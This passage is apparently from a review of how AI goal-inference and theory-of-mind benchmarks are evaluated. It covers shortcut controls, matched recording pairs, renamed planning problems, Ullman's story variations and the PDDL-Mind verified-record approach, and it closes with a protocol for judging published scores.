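Without questions, BALI named the right dish barely more often than GOOD or the small language model, but the robot made far fewer mistakes with BALI. A robot can often help without knowing the exact dish, because several dishes may need the same ingredient. With about two questions per session, BALI's accuracy rose sharply.

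The timing results with questions don't match the accuracy results. If BALI's last incorrect guess came 7% of the way through the session on average, it must have been right for at least 93% of the session, not the reported 79%. The researchers may have measured the two differently, so the claim of very early recognition needs checking.

The systems also received different information. When the language model was used alone, its prompt contained the person's preferences and a list of possible robot actions, but apparently little or nothing about what the person had done so far. GOOD did not use the person's actions either.

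The gap narrowed when the robot had a list of all 30 recipes. BALI made 1.9 mistakes per session without asking questions, while a method that used actions alone made 2.1, although that method also had examples of how to cook each dish. When BALI had such examples and could ask questions, it made no mistakes and named the right dish 95% of the time.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes, so the robot caused every extra step. Three trials with real people went reasonably well, but that is too few to show how BALI handles human error. Ghose and colleagues suggest testing it with people who act suboptimally or change their minds.

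### Language models alone and in combination

Few of these comparisons gave both sides the same resources:

| Comparison | Information | Goal list | Computing | Mistakes by the observed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM and GPT-4, text only | Same text, but BIP-ALM also had training examples | Same two options | Different | Looks in the wrong places |
| LAIP and a direct answer, restaurants | Same | Same | Much more for LAIP | Turns back for no clear reason in some walks |
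| AutoToM and GPT-4o, household questions | Same | Same options | Much more for AutoToM | Looks in the wrong places |
| ThoughtTracing and step-by-step reasoning | Same | Same options | More for ThoughtTracing | Looks in the wrong places |
| CLIPS and GPT-4V | Much more for CLIPS | Same four gems | Not matched | None apparent, but some incomplete requests |
| CLIPS and actions alone | Only CLIPS had the request | Same | Similar planner | None apparent, but some incomplete requests |
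| BALI and a language model alone, open-ended cooking | More for BALI | No list for either | More for BALI | None |

GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) were poor at inferring goals from household searches when asked directly, and LAIP and AutoToM roughly doubled their scores. Much of this gain seems to come from changing the question, since both models were better at judging what a person with a given goal would do than at naming the goal. The later steps of Bayesian inference mattered less in these tests, except for models that couldn't do the arithmetic.

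Letting a model reason longer before it answers may have a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 (2024), which works this way, scored up to 60.2% on the household goal questions with letters in place of names. That is well above every ThoughtTracing result and close to AutoToM's score on the original questions. But newer models can still benefit from added structure, as GPT-5.4 (2026) did from PIP-ToM.

None of these tests includes an agent that makes its own goal unreachable. CLIPS would probably misinterpret the wasted key, because it assumes a Boltzmann agent. A language model might be a better source of the action probabilities, since it has learned from text about people who fail to plan ahead. A tester could ask it how likely someone would be to unlock the first door if they wanted the red gem, and how likely if they wanted the yellow gem. If it answered 0.7 and 0.27, as in the earlier example,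 Bayes' rule would correctly favour red. If it answered as though everyone plans perfectly, the combined system would make the same mistake as the Boltzmann observer.

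## Testing for surface matching

A system can name the right goal without working out which goal explains the agent's actions. It might guess the goal people usually have in that scene, match the last state to one of the goals, name the last object the agent touched, or favour the answer option in a particular position. A tester can detect these shortcuts by changing the test and checking whether the answers change as they should.

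### Controls and their predicted results

| Control | If the system uses a shortcut | If the system infers goals |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's actions | A system that guesses typical goals keeps its score | The score falls to what prior knowledge alone can achieve |
| Rename the objects and actions | A system that relies on familiar words does worse | The score stays about the same |
| Shuffle the options | A system that favours a position changes its answer | It chooses the same goal |
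| Pair recordings that have the same end state but different paths and goals | A system that uses the last state or the last object gives the same answer twice | It gives two different answers, both correct |

If a model scores 70% with the actions and 65% without them, the actions contribute little to its score. A tester can make goals harder to guess from the scene alone by using each scene several times with a different correct goal each time, so that a typical goal is right no more often than any other.

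An average score can hide a model's preference for one answer position, and that preference doesn't necessarily raise the score. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second will score 70% if the two orders are equally common. Reporting the two figures separately would expose a tendency like GPT-4o's to choose the first candidate, which Gusmão and colleagues noticed in planning problems.

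A tester can also remove the answer options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Hi-ToM, a test of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Without them, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The paper concludes that reasoning models look for reasons to support one of the options instead of working out the answer.

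The evidence for that explanation isn't conclusive. The researchers generally limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the same length. The limit may have cut off some of the answers counted as errors. Open answers are also harder to mark when the question is about a goal.

### A matched pair

Matched pairs take more work to design. In this example, an agent in a corridor wants to stand on one of three coloured squares. From left to right, the corridor contains the blue square, the start, a locked door, the green square, a second locked door and the red square. The agent holds the only key, which is blue, fits both doors and can be used only once. A long passage leads from the start around the first door, so an agent that wants the red square should take the passage and save the key for the second door.

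- **Recording A:** The agent wants the green square. It takes two steps left by mistake, then three steps right, unlocks the first door, takes three more steps right and stops on green.
- **Recording B:** The agent wants the red square. It takes one step right, unlocks the first door and takes five steps right, crossing the green square on the way to the second door. It has no key left, so it takes two steps back and stops on green.

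The two recordings differ only in the order of the actions. Both contain six steps right, two steps left and one unlocking, and both end with the agent on the green square, the first door open and the key gone.

| Method | Answer for A | Answer for B | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the typical goal (here, red) | Red | Red | 1 |
| Match the last state to a goal | Green | Green | 1 |
| Match the colour of the last object touched, the key | Blue | Blue | 0 |
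| Choose the first option (here, blue) | Blue | Blue | 0 |
| Ask which goal explains the path | Green | Red | 2 |

An inverse planner that assumes a short-sighted agent can tell the recordings apart. Suppose the agent makes each useful move with probability 0.9 and each pointless one with probability 0.1, and that stopping counts as a move. An agent that wants red unlocks the first door with probability 0.7, and once stuck at the second door, it chooses among the available moves with equal probability. If green and red have equal prior probability, the posterior for green in recording A is 0.92, mainly because an agent that wanted red would probably have kept walking. The posterior for red in recording B is 0.83, because an agent that wanted green would probably have stopped the first time it reached green.

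A tester should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A system that ignores the path will then score zero, while random guessing among three options will get one pair in nine right on average. However, a system can fail the pair without surface matching. A Boltzmann observer that heavily penalises losing a goal would answer green both times, even though it uses the whole path.

### Checking the questions before the models

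A tester can also count how many questions in an existing test a shortcut would answer correctly. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Hi-ToM. The hardest questions in Hi-ToM, called fourth-order questions, ask where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks an object is. In 85% of these questions, the right answer was also either the object's real location or the answer to a question about fewer people.

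The researchers then wrote stories in which each layer of belief depended on a different event. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 92.0% of the first-order questions correctly and 32.5% of the fourth-order ones. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. People also found the questions hard in a small pilot where they couldn't reread the stories. They got 41.7% of fourth-order questions right when a simpler line of reasoning might help and 6.7% when it couldn't.

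The new questions may have introduced a shortcut of their own. Both models did slightly better on fifth-order questions than on fourth-order questions. You et al. suspect this happened because the deepest belief usually depended on one of the earliest events, so a model that named an early location had a good chance of being right. Testers should therefore check their controls for shortcuts too.

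### Renamed planning problems

The best evidence on renaming comes from planning, where a model is given the goal and has to find a plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains and made a second version of each by replacing every action, object and property name with a random string. This doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, because the rules stay the same.

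| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The stronger models depend much less on familiar names, but a model may still recognise a well-known puzzle from its structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the renamed domains, including Sokoban, but never the other four. It solved seven fewer problems in each group than it did with the original names, so recognising the puzzle doesn't seem to explain why it did so well.

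A drop after renaming doesn't prove that a model was matching words, because strange names also make a problem harder to read. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in the same 40 block-stacking problems. An older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 67.5% with normal names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow. At least some of the drop may have come from difficulty using the new vocabulary.

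The choice of new names could matter too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of names for the actions in block-stacking problems, some using misleading English words, such as "attack" and "feast", and others using nonsense words, such as "tltezi". Both kinds remove the right meaning, but a misleading word may also suggest a wrong one. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved none of the problems with either kind of name, so the results of Corrêa and colleagues don't hold for every model and prompt.

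Gusmão and colleagues have not yet run the same experiment on goal recognition, so the closest evidence comes from the household questions in which Kim and colleagues replaced names with letters. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) compares these results across reasoning models. On the goal questions, where guessing would give 50%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.5%, OpenAI's o1-mini 27.6% and its o3-mini at most 44.9%.

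Scores this far below chance suggest that a model is still following a misleading rule after the renaming. A model that predicts people's goal to be whatever is in the container they just opened can apply that rule to "object K" as easily as to a bag of chips. Renaming can show that a model relies on familiar words, but the tester needs matched pairs to detect a rule about the last object or the last state.

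### Small changes to familiar stories

Another way to test for surface matching is to change one detail of a well-known story so that the right answer changes. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass theory-of-mind tests about as well as a nine-year-old. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%.

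Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam had no reason to believe the label:

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | 87% |

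The answers also depended on irrelevant details. When the prompt for the transparent bag ended with what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn at 58%. With an extra space between two sentences of the story, it favoured chocolate at 53%.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions but fails at 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. De Haan and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model may have an ability that unusual wording can disrupt. Finding out which step goes wrong is one way to test this. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could make that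 mistake even if it understood false beliefs.

Newer models do much better. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes, in case the originals had been in the models' training data. With reasoning, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini passed most of the new stories, including the ones about a misleading label. Claude's average score was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.50 without it.

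Models still did poorly on two kinds of changed story. In both, someone puts an object somewhere, leaves, and returns after another person has moved it. The containers are transparent in one kind and the object is on top of them in the other, so anyone can see where it is. GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers, and every other score was zero. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a reader to picture the scene.

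Claude's reasoning also suggests surface matching, since it called one of these stories a classic false-belief task and gave the standard answer. However, the answer key is questionable, because the returning person could see the object but might still walk first to where they left it. A tester should check how people answer the same stories before treating the zeros as clear failures.

These stories are about beliefs, but a tester can also change a rule in a goal inference problem. Ying and colleagues did this when they made the keys in the gem maze reusable.

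### PDDL-Mind: giving the model a verified record

A wrong answer may also come from losing track of what happened. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested this by giving models a record of events that a program had checked. Their system, PDDL-Mind, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the story and writes the initial state in PDDL.
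2. The model translates the story into a list of actions, such as opening a cabinet.
3. A program carries out each action whose preconditions hold, ignores the others and records the result.
4. The model receives the actions, along with a list of what the character has seen and heard after each one, and reasons step by step to an answer.

The researchers wrote the domain by hand. It covers moving, opening and closing containers, picking things up, putting them down and talking.

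They compared three settings to find out where the models needed help. In one, the model had to write its own domain. In another, it had the researchers' domain and its own list of actions, but no verified states. The third was the full system. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in each setting on MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and FANToM, a test based on conversations in which some people miss part of what others say:

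| Setting | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own domain | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Researchers' domain, no verified states | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Researchers' domain and verified states | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without PDDL-Mind, it scored 61.4% on MMToM-QA. Most of the improvement on that test came from the goal questions:

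| Model | Beliefs, model alone | Beliefs, PDDL-Mind | Goals, model alone | Goals, PDDL-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 91.0% | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 70.6% | 80.3% | 42.0% | 68.7% |

Judging by the percentages, the models seem to have answered 200 goal questions on their own and all 300 with PDDL-Mind, so the comparison may not use the same questions. The gain of about 40 points for GPT-4o and Claude is far too large to come from this difference.

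Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure whether a model can parse a story and keep track of its state. They recommend that designers run the same three settings on their own tests. If a verified record is enough to nearly solve a test, they argue, the test measures little reasoning about beliefs or intentions.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The results depend heavily on the form of the information. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o gained 13.5 points when it rewrote the story using a domain it had made up. The researchers' domain added 2.5 points, and the verified states added another 10.9. Accurate state tracking therefore accounts for at most part of the improvement.

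Even the last gain is hard to interpret, because the verified record tracks what the character has seen as well as where things are. The domain includes a "seen" property, and opening a container marks its contents as seen. When Mary opened a cabinet with chips in it and closed it again, the record would show that she had seen the chips. The model needs that fact to rule them out as her goal, and would no longer have to find it in a long inventory. The hand-written domain may therefore supply part of the solution. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may reflect how well the tests fit their domain.

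The PDDL-Mind paper also compares its method with DWM, which models the story as a series of states without a fixed set of rules. With DWM, GPT-4o scored only 28.5% on goal questions, worse than its score without any help. This result fits the idea that models are unreliable at tracking states, but it also fits the idea that the list of seen objects is what helps.

The remaining errors give some support to both sides. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 questions that GPT-4o got wrong when using PDDL-Mind, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from MuMA-ToM. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete, and in the other 27 it was correct but the model reasoned badly. Since the full system gets only about 12% of questions wrong, they estimate that reasoning errors affect about 8% of all questions. That is a small share, but it covers only the errors that remained after the model had help, so it doesn't show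 what caused the many errors the model made alone.

In one of the 27 cases, a character opens a microwave that contains chips and closes it again. GPT-4o noted that leaving the chips there suggested she wanted something else, but then chose the chips because she had done nothing that pointed to the alternative, a remote control. Earlier models made the same mistake on Type 2.3 questions. Here the model can't have made it by losing track of the chips, because the record lists them as seen.

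A more direct test would be to ask the unaided model, whenever it gets a goal wrong, where the object is and whether the character has seen it. If the model answers both questions correctly, its error about the goal is probably a reasoning error. If it gets the location wrong, it has failed to track the scene.

### Is tracking what someone has seen part of goal inference?

One could also argue that some of this tracking counts as theory of mind. Mary's closing the cabinet is evidence against the chips being her goal only if she noticed them, so a system has to work out what she noticed in order to interpret her action.

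Several researchers take this view of related tasks. Ullman counts reasoning about what people can perceive as part of theory of mind. According to *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), models that fail the story about Sam's trusted friend fixate on the latest or most noticeable cue instead of tracking everything Sam has learned. You et al. built their whole test around who witnessed which event. On this view, PDDL-Mind does part of the theory-of-mind reasoning for the model, so the improvement is evidence that the model was poor at that reasoning.

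This objection seems right about the list of seen objects, but less so about the rest of the record. A model that notes the chips are in the first cabinet just tracks the state of the kitchen, as it would to plan a route or answer a question about the room, whereas knowing that Mary has seen them requires taking her point of view. A tester could separate the two by giving one model a verified record of where everything is and another a verified list of what the character has seen. Yi and colleagues would be largely right about what the tests measure if the record of locations produced most of the gain, but if the list did, the tests would be measuring something much closer to goal inference.

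Neither record would solve the problem of the wasted key. The agent in the gem maze can see everything, so a list of what it has seen adds nothing. PDDL-Mind's verified record of states would show that the key is gone and the red gem is out of reach, which might even lead a model to infer that the agent never wanted the gem. The model still has to consider what the agent failed to foresee, which the record doesn't contain.

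### A protocol for judging a published score

1. Find the score on demonstrations that end in failure. If the test has none, its score is not evidence about inferring goals from failed behaviour.
2. Find the score without the agent's actions, and work out what simple rules would score, such as choosing the goal that matches the last state. Compare the model with the best of these as well as with random guessing.
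3. Check whether the model keeps its answer when the options change order.
4. Look for pairs with the same end state but different goals, and count a pair only if both answers are right.
5. Look for results with new names, preferably several sets of them. A drop may come from harder reading, and a stable score doesn't rule out a rule about the last object.
6. List the help each system received, including verified states, lists of what the agent saw, worked examples and extra computing. Don't credit the model with steps that a program did for it.
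7. Read the results for each type of question. A type that falls far below chance suggests a wrong rule, even if the average looks good.
8. Count the separate scenes as well as the questions, and check that people with the same information agree with the answer key.
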